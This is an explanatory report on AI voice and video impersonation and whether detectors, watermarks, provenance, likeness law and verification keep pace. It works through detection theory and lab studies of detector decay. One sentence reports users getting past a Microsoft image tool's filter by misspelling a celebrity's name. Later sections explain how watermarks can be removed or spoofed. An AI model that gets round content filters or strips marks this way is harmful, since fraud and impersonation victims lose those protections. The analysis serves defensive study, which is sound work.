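# Legal and Technical Defenses Against AI Impersonation: Do They Keep Pace With Generation?

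## How AI impersonation works and what is meant to stop it

AI impersonation is the use of generated or altered voice, image or video to pass as a specific real person without that person's consent. The everyday word is "deepfake", which dates from 2017 and first meant videos that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic actors. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK regulator for online safety, uses the word more broadly for any AI-generated or AI-manipulated audio or visual media that misrepresent a person or thing. Ofcom sorts deepfakes by purpose into those that demean, defraud or disinform. AI impersonation is mostly used for fraud and disinformation, where the harm comes from an audience believing the fake, whereas a sexual deepfake can do harm even when every viewer knows it is false.

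The cases vary widely in size. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reported on a fraud against a single family. US prosecutors have also charged three people with stealing about $129 million from companies by impersonating executives and lawyers, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*.

### The forms, and what each needs from the target

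A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Older systems had to train on each new speaker, but current ones use an encoder, a network that turns a short recording into a list of numbers describing how the speaker sounds. A speech model then reads out any text in a voice that fits those numbers. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) traces these encoders to speaker verification, the technology that lets a bank recognize a customer by voice. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for children, reports that modern systems work from a clip of 3 to 10 seconds, so a voicemail greeting could be enough.

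Human hearing is a weak check against voice clones. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person had spoken both. Listeners answered "same" for 59% of pairs that matched a clone with a real recording of its source, compared with 69% of pairs of real recordings of one person and 26% of pairs from different people. They therefore accepted clones only ten points less often than real recordings, and failed to recognize almost a third of the genuine matches.

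Those numbers may not apply to a parent who gets a call in a child's voice. In 78% of trials the listener did not identify the speaker by name, and people match unfamiliar voices much less accurately than familiar ones, so a parent would probably do better. But the listeners heard two clips back to back and were in no particular hurry, unlike a frightened parent on the phone. Machines may not help much either. Tang and Groh expect that a typical bank voice-authentication system would accept clones as the customer, including some that a human listener would reject.

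Video offers more routes. Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026), in *BabelFake*, built a test collection of about 380,000 fake clips from consenting volunteers, using three kinds of manipulation that differ in what the attacker must start with:

- A face swap puts the target's face onto someone else's video and keeps that video's movement, expression and sound. The attacker needs an image of the target's face and a video of another person, who may be the attacker. Early face swaps required training on the specific person, as *Why Fake?* (2026) recounts; later models handle faces that were not in their training data.
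- Lip-sync starts from real footage of the target and alters only the mouth to match new audio, usually a voice clone. The attacker needs existing video, which is easy to find for a politician and harder for a company accountant.
- Portrait animation creates the entire performance, including head movement and expression, from one still photograph. A recording or a video of someone else drives the motion.

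Only three of the 15 generators (models that produce synthetic media) in *BabelFake* predate 2025, which suggests that these tools are replaced quickly.

A fully generated scene has no underlying footage. A model produces picture and sound together from a description, and the likeness has to come from a reference or, for a famous person, from the model's training data. Voice cloning in these models is also improving. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) presents a way to make them imitate a particular speaker's voice from a reference clip.

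On a live call, the fake has to respond quickly to what the victim says, and this has become easier. One of the face swappers in *BabelFake*, DeepLiveCam, runs on a webcam stream, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes cloning systems that synthesize speech in real time or close to it. By 2024, Ofcom had cited romance scammers who took part in live deepfake video calls, and a finance worker who sent fraudsters £20 million after such a call. Money is not much of a barrier either, as the same paper cites one safety firm's estimate that the price of cloning a voice had fallen within a year from over $10,000 to a few dollars.

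### Where the defenses act

Someone can intervene when the fake is made, when it spreads, when the victim decides what to do, or after the loss.

When media is generated, the toolmaker has most of the control. It can refuse certain requests, but users can sometimes get around its filters. Ofcom notes that users got a Microsoft tool to produce sexual images of Taylor Swift by misspelling her name. The toolmaker can also have the generator add a watermark, a hidden signal that a matching detector reads later. The signal might be made of tiny changes to pixel values, for example. Because it is part of the picture or sound itself, it can survive some resizing or recompression.

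Signed provenance is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file and sealed with a cryptographic signature. If anyone alters the record or the content without signing again, the check fails. The main open standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and users see it as Content Credentials. Camera makers can sign genuine photographs under the same standard, so provenance can support a true recording as well as expose a synthetic one. However, ordinary editing tools can strip out the record because it travels alongside the content. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* describes a partial fix, in which a toolmaker has the watermark point to a copy of the record stored outside the file.

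Once a fake is spreading, platforms can try passive detection, which means judging whether media are synthetic from the media alone, without relying on an embedded mark. Some detectors check for lip movements that do not match the speech, or for the faint color changes that blood flow produces in a living face. Most learn from large collections of known fakes, so their accuracy can drop on fakes from generators newer than the training data, a loss called detection decay. Banks and call centers can run the same kind of software during a call.

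Labeling and removal laws also apply mainly at this stage. Labeling laws require toolmakers or platforms to tell viewers that media are synthetic. Removal laws require platforms to take down certain fakes, typically after someone reports them.

When the victim is deciding whether to comply, the useful defenses do not depend on judging the media. Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel whose contact details did not come from the requester. For example, an employee who gets a video call from the finance director hangs up and dials the number in the company directory. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) likewise advises consumers to place the call themselves. The family safe word recommended by the expert in Arshad's article works similarly, because cloning a voice does not reveal the secret. Payment rules apply to the transfer.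 They can require a bank to check the name on the receiving account or to hold a suspicious payment. Some also make the bank repay a customer whom a fraudster has tricked, so part of their effect comes after the loss.

Likeness rights, which give people legal control over the use of their face, voice or identity, are the last of these defenses to take effect. In the United States, the established version is the right of publicity, which, as the law firm post *Is This Real?* explains, protects against unauthorized *commercial* use of someone's name, likeness or voice. States have been adding civil and criminal liability for digital replicas, the legal term for realistic computer-generated likenesses of identifiable people. These rights let the person whose likeness was copied sue or complain, but the person who lost money to the copy is usually someone else.

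### How to read a detector's accuracy

Much of the evidence on passive detection and watermarks comes as a handful of statistics that are easy to confuse. Take ten invented clips, five fake and five real, to which a detector gives suspicion scores from 0 to 100:

- Fake clips: 95, 80, 55, 45, 30
- Real clips: 60, 40, 25, 15, 5

To use a detector's scores, someone must pick a threshold, and the detector flags every clip that scores at or above it. Recall is then the share of fakes that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of real clips that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are fake.

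| Threshold | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% | 71% |
| 50 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 70 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% | 100% |

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real clip. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible pairs, and the fake has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 84%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

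One problem with applying such laboratory numbers in practice is that precision depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, 10 of them from impostors, and runs this detector at the threshold of 50. It catches 6 impostors but also flags about 2,000 honest customers, so precision falls from 75% to 0.3%. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 100 honest customers while catching those 6 impostors.

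The other problem is that a detector can keep a good AUROC when its threshold no longer works. If a poor phone line lowered every score by 20 points, the ranking of the clips would not change, so the AUROC would still be 84%, but recall at the old threshold of 50 would drop from 60% to 40%. A bank that had set its threshold on clean audio would not notice the drop unless it kept testing on known fakes.

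### What each defense depends on

Generators will keep improving, so the main question about any defense is whether it depends on flaws in the fake, the toolmaker's cooperation, platforms preserving a signal, or none of these.

| Defense | Needs an imperfect fake | Needs the toolmaker | Needs platforms to preserve a signal | Also needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive detection | Yes | No | Partly, since compression can erase traces | Training data from current generators |
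| Watermark | No | Yes | Yes | Someone who runs the matching detector |
| Signed provenance | No | Yes, to mark fakes | Yes | Viewers who look at the record |
| Labeling and removal laws | Where platforms find fakes by detection | Where platforms rely on marks | Often | Enforcement, or a report from someone |
| Likeness rights | No | No | No | A defendant whom a court can identify and reach |
| Out-of-band verification | No | No | No | A person who actually makes the check |
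| Payment rules | No | No | No | A payment through a bank that the rules cover |

"Imperfect" refers to flaws the detector can find, which need not be the ones people notice. In Segna and colleagues' tests, the clips that looked most realistic to people were not necessarily the hardest for machines to detect. The limitation in the toolmaker column is more serious than it looks, because the makers of tools built for abuse have no reason to mark anything, and anyone who modifies an open-source model can often remove its marking step. Ofcom warns that widespread marking may also lead viewers to doubt genuine media that carry no mark. That doubt increases the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake.

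The defenses in the three rows with "No" in every column should hold up best as fakes improve, but they apply to fewer situations. Calling back on a known number protects a payroll department but not a voter who sees a fake clip of a candidate the night before an election, since the voter has no request to confirm. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) looked at watermarks, provenance metadata, labels and context notes and found none sufficient on its own, according to MLex's *Deepfake detection needs mix of measures, platforms told in UK watchdog report* (2025). All four depend on a toolmaker or a platform cooperating, so combining them does not remove that dependence.

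No one kind of evidence can test every row. In theory, as generated media become statistically closer to real media, even the best possible passive detector gets closer to guessing, but theory can't establish how close today's generators are. Laboratory tests can measure that because the researchers know which clips are fake and can reserve the newest generators for testing, but their clips are often cleaner than what people see online. Tests on circulating fakes are more realistic but less certain, since they can only include fakes that somebody has already exposed.

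Attacks on watermarks show whether a determined person can remove or forge one, and audits, in which researchers upload marked files and check the results, show whether platforms keep the mark. Neither measures harm, whereas fraud records count actual losses, although victims often cannot tell whether the voice on the phone was synthetic or a human mimic. Comparing losses before and after a payment rule comes closest to testing a defense in use, provided that nothing else changed. Court outcomes show whether a likeness right or a labeling law survives challenge and yields money from a defendant who appears in court, but they leave out impostors whom nobody identified.

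## What theory says about the limits of detection and marking

Passive detection works only if fakes differ from real recordings, and the usual measure of that difference is total variation distance (TV). For any set of possible clips, a real recording has some probability of being in the set, and so does a generated clip. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if the generator produces every clip exactly as often as reality does, and 1 if no clip could come from both.

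In an invented example, clips come in three types, A, B and C. Real clips are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, while fakes are 30% A, 30% B and 40% C. A detector that flags only type C catches 40% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of real clips. One that flags B and C catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 50% of real clips. Both have a recall 20 percentage points above their false-positive rate, and no other rule achieves a larger gap, so the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake clips is 0.2.

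Any detector, whatever its design, chooses which clips to flag. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains that its recall can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and fake clips. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) gives an equivalent result for videos of limited length and resolution. When half the clips are fake, even the best possible detector misjudges a share of (1 − TV)/2.

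### The ceiling on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a ceiling on AUROC. They were writing about text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Recall is at most the false-positive rate plus TV, so the curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV and reaches 100% recall at a false-positive rate of 1 − TV. The triangle above that line has area (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula.

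| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Lowest error rate when half the clips are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 21% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 11% | 45% |

At the TV where the AUROC ceiling is 87.5%, a detector limited to 1% false positives misses about half the fakes. To catch 90% of fakes at that false-positive rate, TV has to be at least 0.89. These figures are optimistic because the best detector often falls short of the ceiling. In the A/B/C example, it has an AUROC of 63%, against a ceiling of 68%.

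The theorem is simple, and most of the argument is over its premise that better generators have a smaller TV. Sadasivan and colleagues supported the premise with two experiments. They trained small language models on an artificial language for which they could calculate TV exactly, and they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, with real web text. In both experiments, TV fell as the models grew. But to make the second calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups, which is a very coarse summary of a text.

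Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if an image generator matches reality exactly, a detector can do no better than always guessing whichever class is more common, real or generated. They then trained the same type of generator on 19 datasets and tested six detector configurations against it. Detection was easiest on datasets of medium complexity, because the generator copied simple datasets almost perfectly and its mistakes on very diverse ones were harder to tell from genuine variety. Larger detectors were more accurate on the diverse datasets than smaller ones, and a fine-tuned, pretrained network was nearly perfect on most of the 19.

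So these generators were some way from the limit, despite the paper's title. The test favored the detectors, though, because they had trained on output from the same generator. The images in the main comparison were only 32 pixels square, and when the researchers raised the resolution of one dataset to 128 pixels, every detector became very accurate. A face in a small, blurry call window is probably harder to judge than the same face in high definition.

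### Whether more footage helps

The ceiling applies to one sample at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has many samples from the same source, such as all the posts of one social media account, so small differences add up. Suppose some quirk appears in 55% of a generator's clips and 45% of real ones, a TV of 0.1. Checking a single clip for the quirk gives an AUROC of 55%, while counting it across 100 independent clips from one source gives about 92%.

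If the total variation distance (TV) between single real and generated samples is above zero, the TV between whole collections of them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of samples required grows as 1/TV² for the single-sample TV, so a TV ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples. In one experiment on text, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised AUROC from 73% to 97%. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) argues that generated images can always be told from real ones. That claim is too strong if it covers generators whose output distribution exactly matches that of real images, because TV is then zero and extra samples add nothing.

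A 30-second video at 30 frames a second has 900 frames but far fewer independent samples, because the frames share a face, a room, a reference photo and a single run of the generator. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples, and the number needed for detection rises with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups. They had in mind sentences on a common topic, so the theorem doesn't give a way to convert frames into independent samples. A frozen picture repeated 900 times is one sample. Real video falls between 1 and 900, and the number probably depends on the flaw being detected. An ear of the wrong shape is wrong in every frame, so the second frame adds almost no evidence. Flicker occurs anew across frames, so evidence of it accumulates, but newer generators have largely removed it.

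*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) applies accumulation to video. Its detector gathers evidence from the compressed stream as a clip plays, and the researchers set its threshold on a sample of real footage to control false alarms. The threshold drifts when later footage differs from that sample. The method covers only fully synthetic video, not face-swap calls.

More samples aren't always available. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) contrasts a chatbot, which an investigator can prompt repeatedly, with a student's essay, which is the only sample. Impersonation includes both situations. Someone on a live call can keep the caller talking, but a voter who sees a 20-second clip of a candidate can't ask for more. A bank could pool the calls of one fraud ring if it knew which calls belonged together.

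### Why compression can only shrink the gap

Phone lines, messaging apps and video platforms all compress what passes through them. If they treat real and fake clips alike, compression can't increase the total variation distance (TV) between them. Anyone with the original clip could compress it and run the same detector, so no detector of compressed clips can beat the best detector of originals. This rule, called the data processing inequality, also covers cropping and screen capture, and sharpening a clip afterward can't restore what compression removed. The GPT-2 experiment sorted words into five groups, which is also a kind of processing, so it underestimated the true TV, sampling error aside.

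If only the fakes in a test collection have gone through a messaging app, a detector may learn to spot traces of the app instead of signs of fakery. Those traces no longer distinguish fakes from real clips once real clips have gone through the app too.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) point out in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that the losses can compound in practice. A fake on a video call can lose detectable traces twice, first because a newer generator leaves fewer of them and then because the conferencing software compresses the picture. A detector on the caller's side, before compression, therefore has a higher maximum accuracy than one at the bank receiving the call, but an impostor is unlikely to install it.

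### Why a determined attacker can remove a watermark

A watermark avoids the ceiling on detection by deliberately making generated output different from real material. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the total variation distance (TV) between marked output and real material can be high, however realistic the output is. A generator's owner can also store everything it produces and search those records for a match. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) argues that the quality of the output doesn't affect this search. But Sadasivan and colleagues cut the method's accuracy on text from 100% to below 60% by paraphrasing repeatedly, and storing users' output raises privacy problems.

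The main theoretical argument against watermarks comes from Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without significantly damaging the output's quality. A weak watermark resists only a specified list of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible, assuming that the attacker can judge an output's quality and can make small random changes that preserve that quality often enough.

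The attack is a random walk. The attacker repeatedly makes a small change to the marked output and keeps it only if the result is still as good. After enough steps, the result is close to a random draw from all outputs of that quality. A usable detector rarely flags material that the generator didn't make, so it can treat only a small fraction of those outputs as marked, and a random draw will almost certainly be unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of the marking scheme.

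Either assumption can fail, because the attacker may judge quality poorly or the walk may take far too long to become independent of its starting point. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on text. After hundreds of edits, language models could still trace every text to its original, and the best automated judge scored only about 77% against human ratings. The walks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% after human quality checks. These results show that the theorem does not yet describe a reliable attack on text that takes little compute. They are weaker evidence about the future, because a walk can remove the watermark well before the text becomes untraceable to its original, and judges improve along with the models. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models become more capable.

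The theorem also applies less neatly to impersonation than to essays. The walk preserves quality but not meaning. A cheating student can accept a different essay that earns the same grade, but an impersonator needs the same face and the same words. This restriction may not help defenders much unless the watermark is tied to the content itself, because a vast number of slightly different pixel patterns show the same person saying the same thing. Semantic watermarks aim to make that tie, and *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) presents one that is likely to survive any edit that leaves the image's semantic representation intact. However, it achieves confident detection by pooling scores over a batch of outputs, and a fraud victim usually has only one output to test.

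Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, found an exact threshold for watermarks that hide a coded string of bits. No such mark survives once an attacker can change more than half of the bits. Intuitively, an attacker with that much freedom can turn the string into random noise, and a detector that still recognized it would also flag random noise in general. The paper also constructs codes that survive changes to any smaller fraction. Reaching the limit doesn't take much skill, since cropping and resizing a picture flipped about half the hidden bits in one recent image scheme.

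### The trade-off between evasion and false alarms

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, studied a simpler attack on images, which adds random noise to a picture and then has a diffusion model clean it up. They bounded the sum of two error rates. The evasion error is the share of marked images that the detector misses, and the spoofing error is the share of unmarked images that it takes for marked:

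evasion + spoofing ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ))) )

W is the average distance by which the watermark moves an image, ᾱ falls from 1 toward 0 as the attacker adds noise, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. The bound depends on the size of the mark relative to the noise. If the mark, scaled down by the same factor as the picture, equals one standard deviation of the noise, the false-alarm and miss rates sum to at least 62%. A detector with 1% false alarms would then miss at least 61% of marked images. If the scaled mark equals four standard deviations, the minimum sum is only about 5%. The bound therefore limits detection of subtle marks far more than detection of strong ones, which noticeably alter the picture. Saberi and colleagues needed a different attack to remove strong marks.

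The total variation argument applies here too, since the attacker adds noise to make the distributions of marked and unmarked images overlap. A better denoising model lets the attacker add more noise without ruining the picture, so progress in generation makes marks easier to remove, even though detecting a mark doesn't depend on flaws in the fake.

Saberi and colleagues spoofed watermarks by blending a watermarked noise image into real photographs, which detectors then classified as AI-generated. A politician could use the same method to discredit a genuine recording. They also extended their theory to passive deepfake detectors, which can be accurate or hard to fool but not both. This trade-off gets worse as fakes become more like real images.

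### Signatures: strong when present, silent when absent

A digital signature depends on a private key, so more realistic fakes do not weaken it. The signer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the fingerprint matches the file and was signed with that private key. Forging a signature without the private key takes an infeasible amount of computation. A valid signature is very good evidence that the key's owner signed this exact file. It is weaker evidence that the content is true, since the owner can sign a fake and a thief can steal the key.

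A missing signature is much weaker evidence than a valid one, because re-encoding or screen capture can strip a signature and most genuine recordings never had one. Suppose 5% of genuine clips arrive signed and no fakes do. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If 99% of genuine clips arrived signed, it would multiply those odds by 100. Absence is therefore informative only where nearly everything genuine is signed, which a company could arrange for its internal messages but nobody can arrange for the open internet. Ho and colleagues add that provenance records show origin rather than intent, so an authentic file can still be used to deceive.

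### What happens when fakes are rare

Even a detector well within these limits has low precision when fakes are rare. If 100 of a bank's million calls come from voice clones, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 clones and flags about 10,000 genuine calls, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 before half the alarms were correct.

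AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common fakes are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single image detector with an ensemble of several detectors. With fakes at 1% of images, 57% of the single detector's alarms were correct, compared with only 13% of the ensemble's. The ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The problem can be far worse for large collections of video. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that deepfakes might be fewer than one in a million in realistic settings. At one in a million, the bank's detector would raise 10,000 false alarms for each fake.

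How much these false alarms matter depends on what the bank does in response. If it freezes accounts, 10,000 angry customers will probably end the program. If it calls customers back on a known number, it makes about 112 callbacks per clone caught, which might be worthwhile for large transfers but not for balance inquiries. An alarm here raises the chance that a call is a clone from 0.01% to 0.9%, which is a reason to check but far from proof. Timing also matters, as Ho and colleagues stress, because even perfect classification prevents nothing if the warning comes after the victim has complied.

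### How fast the gap is closing

None of these theorems shows how fast TV will fall as generators improve. Nobody can calculate TV directly for video, because there are far too many possible clips, but a detector's results give a minimum. If a detector catches 90% of fakes with 1% false positives, TV is at least 0.89 on that material. A detector's failure is weak evidence that TV is small, because a better detector might find a difference it missed.

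That makes detectors' frequent failures on newer generators hard to interpret. The detector's training data may be out of date, in which case retraining will help. Or the gap between real and generated video may have narrowed, and retraining cannot restore it. Longer and sharper videos give a generator more opportunities to make mistakes, so TV for whole clips could stay high even while individual frames become nearly perfect. But theory guarantees no minimum TV. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* notes that two clips need not differ just because a camera made one and a model made the other.

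## Laboratory tests of detectors on newer generators

A detector may fail on a new generator because its training data is outdated or because the gap between real and fake clips has narrowed. Retraining it on the new generator's output and testing it again helps show which. If accuracy recovers, that points to outdated data. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the new training set may have been too small. Two recent studies of fake video ran versions of this experiment. One recovered almost all the lost accuracy, and the other recovered some of it on some generators.

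### How a detector learns

A modern detector usually starts as a general image network already trained to recognize shapes and textures on a very large collection of ordinary pictures. Developers then train it on labeled real and fake examples. For each example, the network outputs a probability that it is fake, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring that probability closer to the right answer. Developers usually also compress, blur and crop the examples so that the detector doesn't rely on traces that a messaging app would erase.

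Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, built a typical detector at the UK's Alan Turing Institute. They cropped the face from up to 50 frames of each video and trained ResNet-50, a 2015 network design, on about 380,000 of these crops. A second network read the features of the frames in sequence to catch inconsistencies over time, but added only about three percentage points of accuracy. When the team instead gave it features from a face-recognition system trained only on real faces, its accuracy at sorting clips by type fell from 94% to 65%. Most of the evidence was therefore in single frames rather than movement, so a longer video may help such a detector less than its number of frames suggests.

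With this training, the network learns to use whatever differences separate the two groups, whether or not they will appear in newer generators. These differences are often quirks of one generator. The Turing team gave their network only the labels "real" and "fake", yet its internal features also grouped the fakes by type.

Such a quirk may not carry over well to other generators. *PulseGuard* (2026) presents a detector that relies on the faint color changes a heartbeat produces in skin, and tests it on seven generators of talking faces. Clips from Real3DPortrait were the easiest to detect when the training data included that generator, with an AUROC of 94%. Without it, AUROC fell to 73%, the largest drop of the seven. Clips from FLOAT were harder to detect even with FLOAT in the training data, but leaving it out lowered AUROC by only two points. High accuracy on a familiar generator is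 therefore a poor guide to accuracy on an unfamiliar one.

Related generators can also share quirks, which helps detectors with generators they weren't trained on. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested an image detector on 21 generators. It was nearly perfect on every latent diffusion model; these models produce a compressed image and then decode it into pixels. Its AUROC was only 86% on Hourglass, which works on pixels directly. They suspect that the detector relies partly on traces of the decoding step, although it did well on some generators without one.

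### Two versions of one dataset

Richings and colleagues measured decay in detector performance with DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos that Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2024) introduced in *The DeepSpeak Dataset*. Versions 1.1 and 2.0 each contain more than 10,000 videos of about 200 consenting people, and the two versions use different people and different tools to make the fakes. Version 1.1 has face swaps and lip-sync, and version 2.0 adds portrait animation. The team trained the same detector design separately on each version and tested both trained detectors on both versions.

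| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Fakes caught (recall) | Real clips wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 90.2% | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 94.5% | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The older detector's recall, which depends on the threshold, fell by about 35 points on the newer fakes, while its AUROC, which does not, fell by less than 10. The false positive rates in the last column suggest that the threshold was not the main cause of the drop in recall. If the scores of all clips had dropped, the detector would have flagged fewer real clips, but it flagged slightly more. Raising the threshold to bring false positives back to 2.7% would have lowered recall further.

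The detector had become worse at telling fake clips from real ones, and moving the threshold could only reduce one type of error by increasing the other. If its scores roughly follow bell curves, an AUROC of 90.2% means it can catch about 82% of fakes while flagging about 18% of real clips. Restoring 98.7% recall would mean flagging most real clips.

When retrained on version 2.0, the same design caught 99.2% of the newer fakes and flagged 0.3% of real clips. By the rule in the previous section, the total variation distance between the real and fake clips was therefore at least about 0.99. The newer fakes had plenty of detectable traces, which a network design from 2015 could find once it had examples. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in the conference version of *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, likewise found that existing detectors did not carry over to their data without retraining.

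The bottom row of the table shows that the newer detector wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the real clips in version 1.1, which better fakes can't explain. The two versions show different people, perhaps with different cameras and rooms, so the change of dataset probably causes some of the drop in either direction. Richings and colleagues attribute the larger forward drop to the higher quality and greater variety of the version 2.0 fakes. Variety alone could explain much of it, because portrait animations make up about half of those fakes and version 1.1 contains none. In the older detector's internal features, the portrait animations fell between real videos and face swaps.

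The paper attributes the loss to six months of progress, but the two versions of DeepSpeak came out eight months apart. The first was released in August 2024, and Barrington (2025) announced version 2.0 on April 10, 2025. More importantly, a dataset can include tools much older than its release. Version 1.1 includes Wav2Lip, a lip-sync tool from 2020, and version 2.0 includes both SimSwap, a face swapper from the same conference, and Memo, a portrait animator from December 2024. The age gap between a tool in version 1.1 and one in version 2.0 therefore ranges from nothing to more than four years. The experiment is good evidence that detectors fail on unfamiliar tools, but it does not give a monthly rate of decline.

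The team also tested how much new data a repair requires. They retrained on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the people in the version 2.0 training set, starting from either the general image network or the old detector. Starting from the old detector worked better with only a few dozen people, but starting from the general network worked better with about 100 or more, apparently because the old detector's specialized features interfered. On portrait animations, with half of the data, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 81% starting from the general network and 62% starting from the old detector.

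Each person in DeepSpeak appears in dozens of videos, so 100 people account for several thousand clips. A laboratory that can run the generator can produce these in days. Collecting that many is much harder when the only examples are fakes found online, and Richings and colleagues expect data collection to be the bottleneck in those cases.

### Fully generated video from 2025 and 2026

DeepSpeak's fakes alter or animate footage of a real person. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on clips in which a model generates the entire scene. Their collection has 271 real and 2,420 generated clips. Each is silent, lasts five seconds and shows one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. The fakes come from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine 1.0.

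For each real clip, a language model described the scene, and the generators made a matching clip from that description. The three open-source generators also made clips from the real clip's first frame. These first-frame clips are closer to AI impersonation because they start from a real person's appearance, while a text description produces someone who only fits it.

The study tested nine detectors published in 2025 and 2026, all trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. On Celeb-DF++, a recent benchmark of face swaps and talking faces, their AUROCs ranged from 75.6% to 94.3%. On DF26, they ranged from 44.0% to 69.7%. The detector that scored best on Celeb-DF++ scored 49.8% on DF26, about the same as guessing.

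Averages hide some strange results. One detector had an AUROC of 92.9% on text-prompted clips from Wan 2.2 but 56.7% on those from HunyuanVideo 1.5. Another scored 13.6% on Grok Imagine, meaning it rated the real clip as more suspicious than the generated one in about 86% of pairs. Reversing its scores would have made it a decent detector for that generator, but a user would need labeled examples to know to do this.

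The fakes in this comparison are both newer and of a different type. A detector that has learned to find the seam of an altered face will find no seam in a scene that a model generated whole. To see how much the old training data mattered, Shykula and colleagues reset their best detector to its general starting point and trained it on official-statement clips from a single open-source generator in first-frame mode. The training set had only 71 real clips and their generated counterparts. They then tested the detector on the other two scenarios and on every generator.

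| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Mean over all generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceForensics++ (2019) | 66.5% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 69.9% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 50.6% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

Training on a very small set of HunyuanVideo clips raised AUROC substantially, to at least 93% on three commercial generators that the detector had never seen. Shykula and colleagues reasonably attribute much of the original failure to outdated data. But AUROC on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70%. Training on Wan 2.2 clips barely changed the mean AUROC over all generators, and training on LTX 2.3 clips lowered it. LTX 2.3 was the newest of the three training sources, so training on clips from the latest release doesn't reliably improve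 detection.

The retrained detectors also struggled with first-frame clips from the generator they had trained on, with an AUROC of 83% for HunyuanVideo and about 78% for both Wan and LTX. Richings and colleagues had reached 99.8% after retraining. The difference may come from the tiny training set, or clips that start from a real frame may carry fewer traces. The test can't separate these explanations.

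It also does not show whether a detector trained on Kling clips would catch them. The commercial clips came through a platform whose terms forbid using them for training. Fraudsters are unlikely to follow such terms, so the restriction slows down only defenders.

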